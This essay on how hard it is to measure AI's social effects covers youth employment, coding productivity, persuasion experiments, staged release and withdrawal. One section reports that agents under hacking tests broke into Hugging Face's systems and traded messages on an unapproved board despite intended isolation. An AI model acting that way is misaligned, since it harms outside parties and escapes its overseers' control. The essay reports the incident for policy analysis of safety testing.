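More than three years after ChatGPT appeared, economists with records of millions of workers still disagree about whether it has made jobs harder for young people to find. It became available almost everywhere at once, so they have no similar country or industry without it for comparison. Its effects are also hard to separate from those of the pandemic, which had just changed office work. Waiting for experience therefore does not guarantee an answer. This makes the Collingridge dilemma worse, because companies may have reorganised around AI before anyone can show what it did.

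Researchers may agree that AI changed something without having measured what matters to the public. According to MIT Sloan's article *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?* (2026), Demirer, Musolff and Yang found that AI raised coding activity by up to 180 per cent but software releases by only 30 per cent, without a corresponding rise in downloads. Perhaps people still need as long to check the code or to decide what to build. A forecaster who correctly predicted the increase in coding, and assumed that releases would keep pace, would have greatly overestimated how much more software people would get.

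### When a test reaches an outside company

So far, the effects on society have come after release. In July 2026, while OpenAI was testing its agents' ability to hack, they broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR's investigation, published in August, found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. OpenAI had meant to keep the agents isolated, but they exchanged messages and files on a board it had not approved.

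Testing before release is supposed to reveal dangers before they leave the laboratory. This test revealed something important about the agents, but it also harmed Hugging Face, which had not agreed to take part. The Chernobyl accident, which was far worse, also happened during a safety test. One incident is not enough to estimate how often such tests go wrong, but an analyst who counts harm only from the day of release will leave this one out.

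### What developers can learn before everyone is exposed

Developers can study some effects on people without releasing a model to the public. In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI was more persuasive than debate champions and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. An experiment like this gives a prediction with a margin of error and exposes only the participants to the AI.

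The prediction may become outdated, though. In a 2023 experiment that Mollen describes, 112 Harvard students received phishing emails, and those written by people worked far better than those written by AI. Models have improved greatly since then, although tricking a student is a different task from persuading a donor.

Effects measured in one conversation are also hard to extrapolate to a whole society. A single charity using the persuasive AI could expect to raise much more money, but if every charity used it, total donations would probably not triple, because donors have limited money and might stop answering. An experiment that gives the AI to a few people cannot measure how others will respond when everyone has it. A regulator can learn from a persuasion study how far one conversation shifts a voter's opinion, but not what happens when all the parties in an election use the same models.

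In a staged release, the developer gives the model to more and more people and watches for problems. The developer learns about harms more by exposing people to them than by predicting them. Suppose a model seriously harms one in 10,000 users each week, and the developer needs about ten cases to notice. A first stage with 100,000 users would produce ten cases in a week, while an immediate release to 500 million people would produce 50,000. Staging would prevent nearly all of that harm, but about ten people would still be harmed before the developer noticed.

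Staged release also works only if the developer measures the right thing. OpenAI's user trial of GPT-4o was a small first stage, and its results favoured release. Effects that take years, such as a loss of skill among people who rely on AI, will not appear in a two-week stage.

Developers could learn more from a staged release if they chose at random who got the model first. In 1998, Mexico started cash payments to poor families in randomly chosen villages and made others wait, so that researchers could compare the two. If companies in randomly chosen regions had received ChatGPT two years before the rest, economists would have a much better estimate of its effect on young workers. This would be difficult today because people in the regions that had to wait could use a competitor's model.

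Monitoring and withdrawal can limit a harm that has already begun. OpenAI could replace GPT-4o within about a day because the model ran on its own computers, but a developer who has published a model's parameters for anyone to download cannot take them back. Withdrawing a model also does not undo all its effects. If AI did reduce hiring, a graduate who couldn't get a first job in 2024 also lost the experience that would have helped her get a second.

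Mollen doubts that monitoring will usually lead to a better design. He argues that an engineer can redesign a toaster that catches fire, but developers cannot easily alter a language model in response to one bad outcome, so the best they can do may be to recall it. OpenAI's work on mental-health conversations suggests that he is too pessimistic about developers, who can retrain a model once they have enough examples of a problem. But his doubt does apply to a school or hospital that rents access to a model, because it can change how it uses the model or stop using it, but cannot correct the model itself.

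People affected by a released system can also have less choice about taking part than volunteers in an experiment. A volunteer in a persuasion experiment can agree to take part and leave halfway through. In *AI Lacks Ethic Checks for Human Experimentation*, published in Issues in Science and Technology, the data governance scholar Linnet Taylor complains that generative AI is an experiment on the public with no formal procedure for considering the harm it might do. In his dissertation, *Prototype Ethics* (2025), Mollen argues that researchers often cannot let people withdraw from a real-world trial without severely changing it. Someone who stops using ChatGPT because she dislikes it still cannot withdraw from a labour market in which employers use it.
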